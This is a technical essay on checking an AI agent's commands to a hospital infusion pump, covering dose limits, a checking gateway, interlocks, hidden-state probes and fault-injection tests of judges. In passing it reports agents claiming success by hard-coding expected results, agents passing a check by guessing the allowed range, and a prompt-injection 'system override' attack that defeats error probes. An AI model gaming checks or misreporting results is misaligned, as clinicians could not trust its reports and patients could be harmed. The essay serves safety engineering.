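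Soft limits also suit agents badly, even though agents don't get tired of alerts. An agent can override a soft limit with another tool call, and a model that has requested 60 mL/h may well confirm it when the pump raises an alert. Every limit should probably be hard for an agent, with overrides reserved for a clinician. The agent also shouldn't have any tool that runs an infusion outside the library.

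Even a limit that nobody overrides misses many errors. Kuitunen and colleagues tested this before their unit introduced limits for four drugs. They set each upper limit 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed the pumps with deliberate errors for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The counts for the fivefold and twofold errors are sums of their published results.

| Error | Test cases | Cases with an alert |
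|---|---|---|
| Ten times the right rate | 32 | 32 |
| Five times the right rate | 32 | 26 |
| Twice the right rate | 32 | 12 |
| The rate for another drug | 98 | 24 |

None of the 32 correct rates caused an alert. Some overdoses also caused no alert, because the limit has to allow the highest dose that any baby of that weight might need. A baby on a low dose can therefore receive several times too much without reaching the limit. For example, the 1 kg baby on the lowest dose of dopamine should get 0.12 mL/h, and five times that rate, 0.6 mL/h, is still below the limit of 0.99 mL/h. The study also had no lower limits, so no underdose could have triggered an alert.

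### The pump's rate through successive checks

The same thing happens on the invented pump. Suppose it can run at 0.1 to 999 mL/h, and its library has a hard upper limit of 30 mL/h (40 micrograms per minute) for this drug. The order allows 5.7 to 6.3 mL/h. A schema check accepts every rate in the table because each one is a number.

| Rate in the call (mL/h) | How the agent might arrive at it | Dose (micrograms per minute) | Device range | Drug limit | Comparison with the order |
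|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | correct calculation | 8 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 9.0 | another patient's order for 12 | 12 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 60 | lost decimal point | 80 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 8.0 | the dose, copied as a rate | 10.7 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 0.1 | minutes not converted to hours | 0.13 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 144 | daily volume entered as an hourly rate | 192 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

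A tighter drug limit wouldn't help much. A maximum of 10 mL/h would still accept 9.0 and would block the dose for any patient who needed more than 13 micrograms per minute. A minimum rate could stop 0.1 but not 8.0 or 9.0. MENTOR's solver could enforce any of these limits, but somebody would still have to supply this patient's order.

### Recalculating the rate from the order

To compare a rate with the order, the software needs the dose, its unit and the drug's concentration as separate fields. It can then calculate the expected rate with ordinary code and apply the tolerance. If the hospital stores orders as free text, someone has to turn them into fields first and can make mistakes in doing so.

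The calculation must also be independent of the agent, or it can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent selects the code for the wrong concentration and the software takes the concentration from that `select_drug` call, both will calculate the same wrong rate. The software should instead read the concentration from the barcode on the bag. It should also use the wristband scan to fetch the order itself, in case the agent fetched another patient's. If the agent has a calculator tool that runs the same code as the check, a bug in that code affects both.

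Recalculating the rate from the order cannot detect a mistake in the order itself. If the doctor types 80 micrograms per minute instead of 8, the software calculates 60 mL/h and accepts it. The drug library's limit of 30 mL/h would stop this rate, so the pump still needs the library, even though comparing the rate with the order is a stricter check for most errors.

Once software can calculate the rate, a `set_ordered_rate` tool could set it without the agent copying or converting anything, as `give_ordered_bolus` does for boluses. Hofmann and colleagues similarly gave the model a tool that calculates relative changes, such as a 10% reduction. Kuitunen and colleagues also recommend this kind of link for human users, with the electronic record filling in the pump's rate and a nurse verifying it before starting the pump. They warn that such links introduce other problems, such as outdated libraries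 and units that differ between the record and the pump.

However, the software then loses a warning sign. An agent that writes 9.0 has probably misread something, and it may tell the nurse the wrong dose or misjudge the next step. As a compromise, the agent can state the dose it believes the doctor ordered. The software then compares this dose with the order but calculates the rate itself.

### Requiring units

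A tool can require a unit next to each number. If the agent copies the dose and its unit together, the call contains "8 micrograms per minute", and the software can convert or reject it.

A unit check works only if the agent takes the unit from the same place as the number. If a tool accepts only mL/h, the model will write mL/h even after a number it copied from the dose. It's better to let the tool accept the dose in the order's unit and leave the conversion to code. The agent could still write milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold error, but comparing the dose with the order would catch it.

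### Tracing a value to its source

The software can also reject any value that it can't trace to a source. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of when models wrongly make or omit tool calls, uses a simple version of this check, a detector that flags any call containing a value nobody had given the model. This would catch a concentration that the agent made up.

On the pump, however, it would reject the correct rate of 6.0, because the agent has to calculate that number and it does not appear in the order. It would accept a wrong rate of 8, because the order does contain an 8. A useful trace should therefore name the order, field and version the agent used for each number in the calculation, so that the software can look up each number and repeat the calculation.

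Tracing a parameter confirms that it has a source, but not that the source is the right one. The 20 mL/h left over from the previous patient would pass because it comes from the pump's memory. The software therefore has to require that the value come from this patient's current order.

### Reading the setting back

After `set_rate`, the software can read back the rate stored in the pump. The pump must return the rate it will use, not a copy of the message it received. This check detects problems that arise after the agent's call, such as a lost message, a faulty conversion in the software that communicates with the pump, or a nurse changing the rate by hand.

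The software should compare the reading with the rate calculated from the order. Comparing it with the agent's call doesn't detect the agent's own mistakes, because a mistaken call for 9.0 matches a reading of 9.0. The software should also run this check every time. In the system Hofmann and colleagues built, the model can use a reading tool to confirm a change, but it might not always do so.

The software can also show the nurse how long the infusion will last, as ISMP Canada recommended. A 50 mL bag lasts 8 hours and 20 minutes at 6.0 mL/h, but only about 5.5 hours at 9.0 mL/h. A nurse who expects the bag to last the whole shift has a fair chance of noticing the difference.

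### Gecko: a language model as validator

Some values depend on free text that ordinary code can't interpret, so a developer may want a second language model to check them. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a check works. Gecko is a simulator in which an agent can try out tool calls before making real ones. Its validator applies a schema check, then asks a language model whether each value makes sense. For example, if a tool needs a stock symbol such as AAPL and the agent writes "Apple Inc.", the value passes the schema check because it is text.

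For the test, GPT-4o wrote calls for tasks that each needed one call. Calls that passed the benchmark's official evaluation counted as correct. Human annotators sorted the others into errors of form, such as a missing field, and errors of meaning, such as an implausible value.

| Model in the validator | Correct calls accepted | Form errors detected | Meaning errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
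| GPT-4.1 nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The validator missed 29% to 37% of the meaning errors but raised no false alarms. Its instructions tell the model to accept a value if it is unsure, which may partly explain both results. On a pump, the validator should reject doubtful values instead. It would then detect more errors but also raise false alarms.

The validator would probably do worse on a near-miss rate than these figures suggest. In its published prompt, the model is instructed to compare each value with the tool's description and common sense. The prompt doesn't include the user's request, although the paper's main text lists it as an input. Without the order, 9.0 mL/h looks like a sensible rate. A developer could add the order, but the model would then have to do the same conversion as the agent, and ordinary code does that more reliably. A language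 model is more useful for a note such as "half the usual dose until the blood results are back". It could alert the nurse that the note conflicts with the dose in the order.

### Looking for errors in the model's hidden states

All these checks need some information about the right value. Several studies from 2026 instead tested whether a model's hidden states differ when it writes a wrong call. Such a difference could let a builder detect errors without having the order.

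Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small classifier on the hidden states of three models as they made calls to calculators and similar tools. It judged 73% to 86% of calls correctly. Asking the model for the same call three times and comparing the answers was more accurate, at about 94% to 95%, but took several times as much computation. Healy and colleagues combine all types of error in one score, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier detects wrong values. Comparing repeated answers can also miss errors that come from the input, because an agent that has the wrong patient's order in its input will probably write 9.0 all three times.

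Yeats and colleagues tested wrong values separately, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states at the end of a call. On the benchmark with 750 requests, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80 for errors of all types, and they worked better on larger models. On a second dataset of about 35,000 requests, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.98, though slightly lower when the probes had to detect only wrong values.

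A probe for wrong values did much worse when Yeats and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Its AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. A hospital's pump would also be new to the probe, unless the team collected and labelled many wrong calls by its own agent.

False alarms are a problem even without a change of dataset. Probes that Yeats and colleagues set to detect 90% of errors also flagged about 34% of correct calls by models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% by models with about 8 billion. Suppose a pump agent built on one of the larger models makes 1,000 calls, of which 10 are wrong. The probe would catch 9 of the 10 but also stop about 337 correct calls. These rates are uncertain because the test data contained only about 20 to 34 errors for each of the larger models.

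Attacks can make a probe perform worse than chance. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs of three models and tested them on ordinary runs and three kinds of attack. The worst result was for a 14-billion-parameter model under an attack called system override. The probe's AUROC was 0.431, so it tended to rate wrong calls as less risky than correct ones. A much simpler signal, the model's average uncertainty across the tokens in its call, scored 0.758.

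This simpler signal beat the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, although the difference was statistically significant only in the worst case. On ordinary calls, however, Yeats and colleagues' probes beat a similar measure of uncertainty. One possible reason is that Bhandari and Lingthep read the hidden states just before the model wrote its call, when the wrong digit didn't exist yet.

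Builders can use probes only on models whose hidden states they can access, which rules out most commercial ones. For a pump, comparing the rate with the order takes less work and is far more accurate. A probe might be worth trying for values that can't be checked against a reliable source, but only as a reason to ask the nurse. A low risk score shouldn't be enough to approve a rate.

### Setting a tolerance when the right value is a clinical judgement

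The order in the example gives one dose, so the tolerance only has to cover rounding and the pump's accuracy. Many orders for this kind of drug are less specific. A doctor may ask staff to keep the patient's mean blood pressure between 65 and 75 mmHg and let them choose the dose. Two competent nurses might then choose different rates, and both could be right. The ventilator agent that Hao and colleagues tested has this problem with six settings at once.

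It helps to separate choosing the dose from calculating the rate. The agent can propose a dose, such as 10 micrograms per minute, and a clinician can approve or change it. Once the dose is set, there is again only one correct rate (7.5 mL/h for 10 micrograms per minute), and the software can apply the same 5% tolerance as before.

If approving every change takes too long, the doctor can set limits in the order. In this invented example, the dose must stay between 4 and 20 micrograms per minute, and the agent may change it by at most 2 at a time, with at least ten minutes between changes. On the pump, this means rates from 3.0 to 15.0 mL/h in steps of up to 1.5. From 6.0 mL/h, the agent could go to 7.5 and then, ten minutes later, to 9.0, but it could not go directly from 6.0 to 9.0.

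Limits on range and step size don't stop a change in the wrong direction. If the patient's blood pressure is too high, the agent should reduce the rate, perhaps from 6.0 to 4.5 mL/h. If it gets the sign wrong and sets 7.5 mL/h, the new rate is still within both limits. To catch this, the software needs the blood pressure reading and a rule that blocks any increase while the pressure is above the target.

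Limits on each step also can't replace a limit on the total change. If the software only required each new rate to be within 5% of the last one, five successive increases could raise the dose by 28%. Clinicians can set different limits above and below the intended dose. If too little of a drug is more dangerous than too much, they can allow a smaller departure below the intended dose than above it.

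Clinicians have to choose these limits and may have little evidence to guide them. Kuitunen and colleagues set theirs 10% above the highest usual dose to allow for rounding, and had a neonatologist review them. They used only soft limits, because patients in intensive care sometimes need more than the usual maximum. For such a patient, an agent should ask the doctor for a new order instead of overriding the limit.

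A team can also show the same recorded cases to several clinicians, who each choose a rate without seeing the others' answers. If their choices for one patient range from 7 to 11 mL/h, a narrower tolerance would reject rates that competent people consider right, although some rates in that range may still be unsafe. When experienced clinicians disagree this much, the team should consider whether the agent should choose the dose at all.

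## Placing the checks between the agent and the device

A rate check gives no protection if the agent can bypass it to reach the pump, or if the doctor changes the order between the check and the command. The checks therefore have to form a single path that ends at the pump. A gateway program runs them and alone holds the credentials for commanding the pump, so a call that fails any check does not reach the pump.

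### Nine stages for each call

The gateway puts every call through these stages in order. Calls that only read data skip the ones that don't apply.

| Stage | Condition for passing | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The call has the required fields, names and data types | `set_rate` with "six" |
| Target identity | The pump and patient are the ones for this task | `start` for the pump at the next bed |
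| Permitted operation | The order and the pump's state allow the operation | `give_bolus` when the order has no bolus |
| Order | Everything that must come first has happened | `start` before `set_rate` |
| Value | The value is within tolerance of the one calculated from the order | `set_rate` with 9.0 |
| Freshness | The order and the pump's state haven't changed since the gateway read them | `start` after the doctor has lowered the dose |
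| Human approval | A clinician has approved this exact call, if its operation needs approval | `pause` without a clinician's approval |
| Execution | All the conditions still hold when the pump acts | `start` just after air enters the line |
| Reading back | The pump is doing what the call requested | a rate of 6.0 that the pump stored as 0.6 |

The gateway must identify the pump before it can look up the permitted operations, and it must identify the operation before it can check any number in the call. Placing approval after these automatic checks, which take very little time, saves the nurse from reading calls that the gateway would reject.

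The results of the earlier checks can go out of date while the gateway waits for approval. If the nurse takes two minutes to answer, the doctor may have changed the order in the meantime, so the gateway has to repeat the checks on state, order and value before it executes the call.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a similar gateway for an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a vehicle fleet. The design also includes trying each action in a simulator before sending it to a vehicle. The paper presents this as an example, without measurements. A simulator would add little when the order gives one fixed rate, but it might help if the agent adjusts the dose repeatedly.

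### Checking and acting in one step

Suppose the gateway finds no alarm, and air enters the line 50 milliseconds later, just before `start` arrives. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested this kind of gap on a small database service. In 36 test episodes, another program changed the data between the last check and the agent's action.

Methods that used only language models to check actions beforehand all let the same 12 unsafe actions through. A rule-based check run as a separate step let through 16. The researchers then ran the same rules inside the database transaction that carried out the action, so that nothing could change between the check and the action. Nine unsafe actions still got through, all because of conditions that the rules didn't cover, such as a withdrawn approval. A check that covered every condition inside the transaction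 let none through in all 216 episodes of the study, and 81% of the tasks were completed safely.

The study timed these changes for the worst moment. With random timing, a change fell into the gap in 4 of 20 episodes. The study therefore shows that the gap is dangerous, but not how often a change would fall into it in a real system.

The last check for the pump belongs in the firmware. The gateway can send `start` with the version number of the pump state it checked, and the firmware can refuse the command if the state has since changed, for example because of an air alarm or because somebody changed the rate by hand.

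It doesn't cover the doctor's order, which is in the hospital's record system. The gateway can read the order's version just before and just after sending `start`, and alert the nurse if it has changed. If the remaining gap is one second, a pump running at 6.0 mL/h delivers about 0.13 micrograms, which is negligible. But the pump may deliver much of a bolus before anyone reacts, so the record system could lock the order until the pump confirms the dose.

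### The device's own interlocks

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents a dangerous action no matter what command the device receives. The pump's interlocks should work without any information from the agent or the gateway, because the gateway is also software and can have bugs. The Therac-20's separate circuits, for example, kept the beam off despite a software error. The agent shouldn't have a tool that changes or disables an interlock.

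US rules already require some of this for pumps that take commands from an outside controller, such as a program that calculates insulin doses. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), such a pump must continue to operate safely when it receives data outside the specified limits, and it must record every command, confirmation, alarm and loss of connection. Its maker must also show that it detects hazards such as blockages and air in the line. The FDA classifies the controller that calculates insulin doses as a separate device. These rules weren't written for language models, but the requirements on the pump make sense whatever kind of program sends the commands.

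### LoopHIL: limits in code on real hardware

*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of this kind on radio equipment. Six models attempted four tasks, the hardest of which was getting a low-power tag to send data to a commercial receiver. Each model tried each task once with ordinary coding tools and once through LoopHIL, which checks properties such as power and frequency before a command reaches a device. If LoopHIL refuses a command, the agent receives an error. The agent can run its own scripts, but they can't bypass the limits because they have no access to USB, serial ports or the network.

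On the simplest task, agents without LoopHIL transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the requested power, or roughly 80 times that power. With LoopHIL, every run kept to the requested power. Completed runs also rose from 13 to 19 out of 24. The limits evidently didn't prevent useful work, though the improvement probably came from LoopHIL's other tools and its expert notes.

The gateway should read back the result itself, because agents sometimes report success that independent checks don't support. In the study, this happened in seven of the ordinary runs and four of the LoopHIL runs. All eleven cases came from the two smallest models, which sometimes wrote the expected result into their code.

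A read-back can also measure the wrong thing. LoopHIL's built-in test tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so a radio link could pass the test and still fail in use. Similarly, the pump may report a stored rate of 6.0 mL/h while its motor slips. A flow sensor or the weight of the bag would better show how much drug the pump is delivering.

### A medical gateway tested without execution

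Gerlach and Fischer applied many of these stages to medical devices but stopped before execution. Their gateway connects medical devices to agents. The devices use SDC, a standard for exchanging data and commands between medical devices, and the agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and outside tools. The devices were a patient monitor and a ventilator, both simulated.

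The gateway offers measurements and alarms as read-only resources, with names, units and timestamps. If a device sends a measurement with an unknown code, the gateway marks it as unknown instead of inferring its meaning. The gateway also offers a few operations as dry-run tools, which check a proposed command and return a verdict without sending the command.

One of these tools handles FiO2, the percentage of oxygen in the air that the ventilator delivers. It accepts values from 21 (ordinary air) to 100 (pure oxygen), a range that includes every possible mixture of the two. It would therefore accept 90% for a patient who needs 45%.

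Each proposal records the device, the operation, the value, the version of the device's state and an expiry time. When a person approves a proposal, the gateway repeats its checks. If the state has changed, the gateway rejects the proposal, and the approver can't override the rejection.

Gerlach and Fischer tested the gateway's rules in several ways:

- Fourteen cases sent device updates in a controlled order, including late, duplicate, invalid and missing ones. The gateway handled all of them as intended. For example, it rejected a proposal tied to version 1 of the state after version 2 had arrived.
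- Seven policy cases contained proposals to change the oxygen or the end-expiratory pressure, or to acknowledge an alarm. The gateway accepted the three valid proposals and rejected the four faulty ones.
- Seven approval cases ended as intended, with two proposals approved, one denied, three expired and one still waiting. No clinicians took part, and the gateway didn't verify the approver's identity.

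They also asked five language models to interpret the device data, for example to say which alarm was active or which reading was out of date. Each model did 28 tasks three times, and 414 of the 420 answers passed. In the six failures, the text of the answer contradicted one of its fields. GPT-OSS 20B wrote three times that no alarm was active but set the alarm field to "true". GPT-4.1 mini correctly ignored an instruction hidden in the data, but all three times it set a field indicating that it had followed the instruction. A nurse who read only the text would not have known that the field contradicted it, so an approval screen should show the fields that the gateway will act on.

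The 414 passes measure how well the models read device data, not how well they operate devices. A conventional program also passed all 28 tasks.

The gateway never executed an operation. Its software would not load any configuration that allowed writing to a device, and a counter of attempted operations stayed at zero. This is good evidence that the boundary held in the tests, but the write path is untested, so the study can't show what would happen if a response got lost or a ventilator carried out only part of a command. Gerlach and Fischer write that a write path would need authenticated users, limited delegation of authority, verification after each operation and risk management by the hospital. They want to test the gateway on real networks in read-only mode first.

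Reading a device's state through the SDC software typically took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds in local tests, so an agent's information about a device may be more than a second old when it arrives. This is another reason to put the last check in the device itself.

### Checks that share a faulty data source

Suppose the gateway keeps a copy of the hospital's orders and updates it every ten minutes. The doctor lowers the dose from 8 to 5 micrograms per minute, but the copy still contains 8. The agent calculates 6.0 mL/h from the copy, and this rate passes the rate check because the check uses the same copy. A second language model using that copy would produce the same result. The freshness check also passes if it compares version numbers within the copy.

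Zheng, Li and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of computer-administration tasks. Two small models checked proposed actions, and an action went ahead only if both checks approved it. One check always used data from the same origin as the agent's. The other check varied:

| Model and data in the other check | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same origin | 74.2% |
| Different model, same origin | 62.9% |
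| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped far more than changing the model. Two different models that shared an out-of-date source approved 81.7% of the unsafe proposals. This fell to 7.3% when one of them used an independent source instead, but it was still 41.4% when every source was out of date.

The extra safety came with a lower completion rate. With different models and an independent source, the system safely completed only 27.5% of tasks, compared with 40.6% when both models used data of the same origin. The safety benefit disappeared in a test on financial questions, where one of the checking models rejected every answer. Both models had about 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might make better use of independent data.

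On the pump, the gateway should read every value at its origin, as the rate check does when it reads the barcode on the bag. The team can list where each check's data originates. When it estimates how likely the checks are to fail together, it can count those with the same origin as one check.

### What happens after a refusal

When a check fails in Nowaczyk's fleet example, the system takes no action, gives a short explanation and calls a person. The same approach works for the pump, provided that taking no action normally means leaving the current treatment running, not stopping the device. If a drug is supporting the patient's blood pressure, stopping the pump could be more dangerous than carrying out the call that the gateway refused.

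How urgent the alert is depends on what the pump is doing:

| Situation | What the pump does | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests 9.0 mL/h while the pump runs at the ordered 6.0 | continues at 6.0 | routine |
| The gateway refuses the first `start` | stays stopped | prompt, because the patient is waiting for the drug |
| The doctor lowers the dose to 5 micrograms per minute, and the agent requests a wrong new rate | continues at 6.0, which is now 60% too fast | urgent |
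| Air enters the line | its own interlock stops it | urgent |
| The gateway crashes or loses its connection | continues at a rate that clinicians have approved for this case | urgent |

FDA requires the pump to maintain safe therapy when it loses contact with its controller, for example by returning to a pre-programmed safe rate. The safe rate could be the patient's usual background rate for insulin, but would more likely be the last confirmed rate for a blood pressure drug. An alarm from the pump itself doesn't depend on the failed connection.

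The gateway can also return the reason for a refusal and let the agent try again, but it should limit retries. Zheng, Li and colleagues gave models new data after 192 unsafe proposals and allowed one more try. Even when the data came from an independent source, 69.8% of the new proposals were unsafe. After one or two refusals, the gateway should alert the nurse.

An agent can pass a check on its second attempt without correcting the mistake that made the first one fail. If the error message states that the rate must lie between 5.7 and 6.3 mL/h, an agent that has read the wrong patient's order can pass by choosing any number in that range. It may then tell the nurse the wrong dose, so the message should send the agent back to the order without revealing the permitted range. Dantas and colleagues point out that blocking single calls does not ensure that the whole task is safe, because an agent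 may find another unsafe route.

### Blocking errors without blocking useful work

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured the trade-off between safety and usefulness for agents' shell commands. An automated checker tested 9,930 commands, a fifth of them valid. It checked the syntax, whether the named program existed, and whether that program accepted the options given.

| What the program checked | Invalid commands detected | Valid commands flagged |
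|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus options written out as words | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| The same, plus all options except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| The same, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

The exact percentages partly reflect how Althoubi built the test. Half of the invalid commands had bad syntax or named a program that didn't exist, so checking only for these two errors was bound to catch about half. None of the invalid commands contained an ambiguous option, so ignoring such options couldn't reduce detection.

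All of the false alarms involved valid options that were missing from the checker's reference list. The equivalent on the pump would be a drug with no entry in the library, or an order that exists only as free text. Completing the reference data removes such false alarms without the additional missed errors that loosening the check would cause.

Althoubi recommends blocking a command when a check is certain to be right and only warning when the check could be wrong. On a pump, a warning that the agent can ignore would be no better than a soft limit, so doubtful calls should go to the nurse. Even a 7% false alarm rate would be too high for this, because if false alarms occurred independently, about 30% of correct five-call traces would contain at least one.

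Althoubi also tested ways of applying edits to program files that had changed slightly since the agent read them. A cautious method, which refused any edit whose place in the file was unclear, misplaced only one edit in 8,320 trials. But it successfully applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, while a method that accepted approximate matches successfully applied 98% and misplaced 2.3%.

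Edits located by line number were far worse. When the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of them damaged it without an error message. A tool that selects "the third pump in the list" would have the same weakness, because the list can change after the agent reads it and before it makes the call. If the call contains the pump's serial number instead, the gateway can reject the call when the number doesn't match.

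Device builders can apply these results only in part. A false alarm in a shell usually wastes one of the agent's steps, but on a pump it can delay a drug. Althoubi's checks also test only whether a command is valid, not whether it is the right one, so a similar check would accept `set_rate` with 9.0.

### What a person needs to see before approving

A nurse can judge things that the gateway can't, such as whether the ordered dose still suits a patient whose condition has just changed. She is much less reliable at noticing a slightly wrong number. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, summarises a 2018 simulation in which emergency and critical care nurses treated a patient with sepsis. Nurses working alone detected the wrong vial 54% of the time but a wrong weight-based dose only 9% of the time. With a second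 nurse, the figures were 100% and 33%.

A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading its label, but a wrong dose looks like any other until somebody works out the right one. The same is true of a wrong rate of 9.0 mL/h on a pump that often runs at such rates.

A 2026 simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They detected 66.3% of the planted errors when one nurse checked and 77.7% when two checked independently. Double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines and didn't significantly help nurses with less than five years' experience. The simulation included 640 opportunities to detect an error in 1,160 doses. Errors are much rarer on a real ward, where nurses may well be less alert to them.

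The approval screen can do the comparison for the nurse. Each of the three failures needs different information:

| Failure | What the screen should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation | the physical effect, next to what the order allows | "Give 480 micrograms all at once. The order has no bolus." |
| Wrong order | the missing step and its consequence | "Start at 20 mL/h, the previous patient's rate. No rate set for this patient." |
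| Near-miss parameter | the resulting dose, the ordered dose and the difference | "9.0 mL/h gives 12 micrograms per minute. The order is for 8. This is 50% too much." |

A working gateway would have blocked all three calls, so these messages matter only if a check fails or is missing. More often, the nurse or doctor will approve a dose that the order does not fix. The screen should then show the current dose, the proposed dose, the latest blood pressure and the target.

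History is especially important for catching errors of order, because an early `start` looks normal without it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared approval screens for software agents. Showing reviewers the relevant history accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Reviewers who also saw a summary of the consequence made even fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster, although the size of this further benefit is very uncertain. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

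A wrong summary of this kind is dangerous because people may trust it without looking further. The gateway should therefore generate the summary from its own log and the pump's data, never from the agent's explanation. If the log contains no wristband scan, the screen should show that none was recorded.

Specific prompts also work better than general ones. In a test summarized by ECRI, nurses doing the second check used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. They found 15% of these errors when the checklist didn't mention the patient's identifiers and 80% when it told them to verify the identifiers. So "Does the wristband match this name?" is probably a better prompt than "Are you sure?"

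Even a good screen loses its value if people see it too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents working on files. In 80 of them, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it as they gained experience. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first, although the code changes hadn't become smaller. Some of these reviewers may have learned that the agents were reliable, but the pattern also fits people becoming less careful.

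People also disagree about which calls are risky enough to need approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions with only moderate agreement (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A hospital should therefore keep its fixed approval list short. For this pump, the only addition to `give_bolus` and `pause` might be doses that the order leaves open.

When the software has no reliable order to compare with the agent's call, as with a telephone order, the nurse could type the dose before the screen shows the agent's value, and the software could then compare the two. This is the kind of independent check ISMP Canada recommends, because the agent's 12 micrograms per minute can't influence what the nurse enters. Typing the dose takes longer than pressing a button, and the comparison can't detect a dose that both the nurse and the agent misheard.

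## Testing the checks with deliberately inserted faults

A team can find out how many faulty calls the pump's gateway would stop by inserting known errors into correct traces and counting how many the checks reject. This is faster than waiting for the agent's own mistakes, because a good agent makes few of them and somebody has to notice the ones that get through. Software engineers have tested their test suites this way since the 1970s and call it mutation testing.

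### How to insert the faults

For the pump, the procedure could go like this:

1. Collect traces of tasks that the agent completed correctly in a simulator, and verify each one.
2. Copy each trace and insert one fault, recording its type and position.
3. Rerun the changed calls in the simulator, so that the pump's responses fit them.
4. Make more copies with harmless edits, such as 6.00 instead of 6.0.
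5. Run each check on the originals, the faulty copies and the harmless copies.
6. Report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately for wrong operations, wrong orders and near-miss parameters.

A team cannot validly measure a check's false alarm rate on originals it selected using that same check. In a study of clinical agents, Ghafouri kept only originals that a rule-based checker had accepted, so that checker's false alarm rate on them was zero by construction.

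The third step prevents accidental clues. Suppose a developer moves `start` in front of `set_rate` in the log, but the pump's response to `start` still reads 6.0 mL/h. A judge may flag the trace because a rate appears before anyone set it. On a real pump the response would read 20 mL/h, and the judge would have to notice that the calls were in the wrong order.

An inserted fault can also leave the trace correct, for example when the agent called `set_rate` twice with 6.0 and the developer deletes one of the calls. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, avoided this in their test set by excluding any trace where a second successful call had the same name and parameters as the one they changed.

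### Why detection alone is misleading

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted 300 faults into traces from a simulated customer-support desk. A judge model with 8 billion parameters flagged 297 of them (99%), but it also flagged all 100 correct traces.

Mohammadi proposes a measure called paired discrimination, which compares each faulty trace with the correct original it came from:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty trace − pairs where it flags only the original) / all pairs

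Paired discrimination equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate on the matching originals. Suppose a judge checks 100 pairs of faulty and original traces. It flags both traces in 30 pairs, only the faulty one in 55, only the original in 5 and neither in 10. Its detection rate is 85%, its false alarm rate is 35%, and its paired discrimination is (55 − 5) / 100 = 0.50. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

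The measure is fairer than detection alone because some tasks look suspicious to a judge even when the agent did them correctly. One of Mohammadi's judges, a 14-billion-parameter model that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. It flagged none of the 50 cases in which the agent correctly refused a refund because the deadline had passed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Faults that Mohammadi could insert only into refunds therefore got high detection rates, although the judge had not detected the faults themselves.

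This judge detected between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of four types that left the reply unchanged. Its paired discrimination on these faults was necessarily zero, because it received the same text for the faulty trace as for the original. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of the 100 correct traces.

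The same thing would happen on the pump. An agent that starts the pump at 20 mL/h and then sets the rate to 6.0 can truthfully finish with "The infusion is running at 6.0 mL/h", and so can an agent that did everything in the right order. Even a more capable judge couldn't tell the two apart from that sentence alone.

Paired discrimination should still be reported with the detection and false-alarm rates behind it. A check that detects 90% of faults with 10% false alarms scores 0.80, as does one that detects 81% with 1% false alarms, but a nurse would find them very different to work with.

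### Ghafouri's test of clinical judges

Ghafouri used this method on agents that work in health records. The traces came from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks. In these tasks, an agent looks up results, records measurements and orders drugs, tests or referrals on a simulated record server. Only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 tasks on replacing potassium or magnesium. Two open-weight agents attempted every task twice. The final set had 193 correct original traces (137 from the agents and 56 from scripts), 416 copies with one fault each, and 60 copies with harmless edits such as reordered fields.

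Six open-weight judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters then read the traces with four levels of evidence. These are their average results when Ghafouri instructed them to examine each step:

| What the judge could read | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
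| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

About three-quarters of the faults left the final answer unchanged, so a judge that read only the answer could not have found them. These judges did no better on the faults that changed the answer, because they could not tell that a potassium value, for example, was wrong without comparing it with the record.

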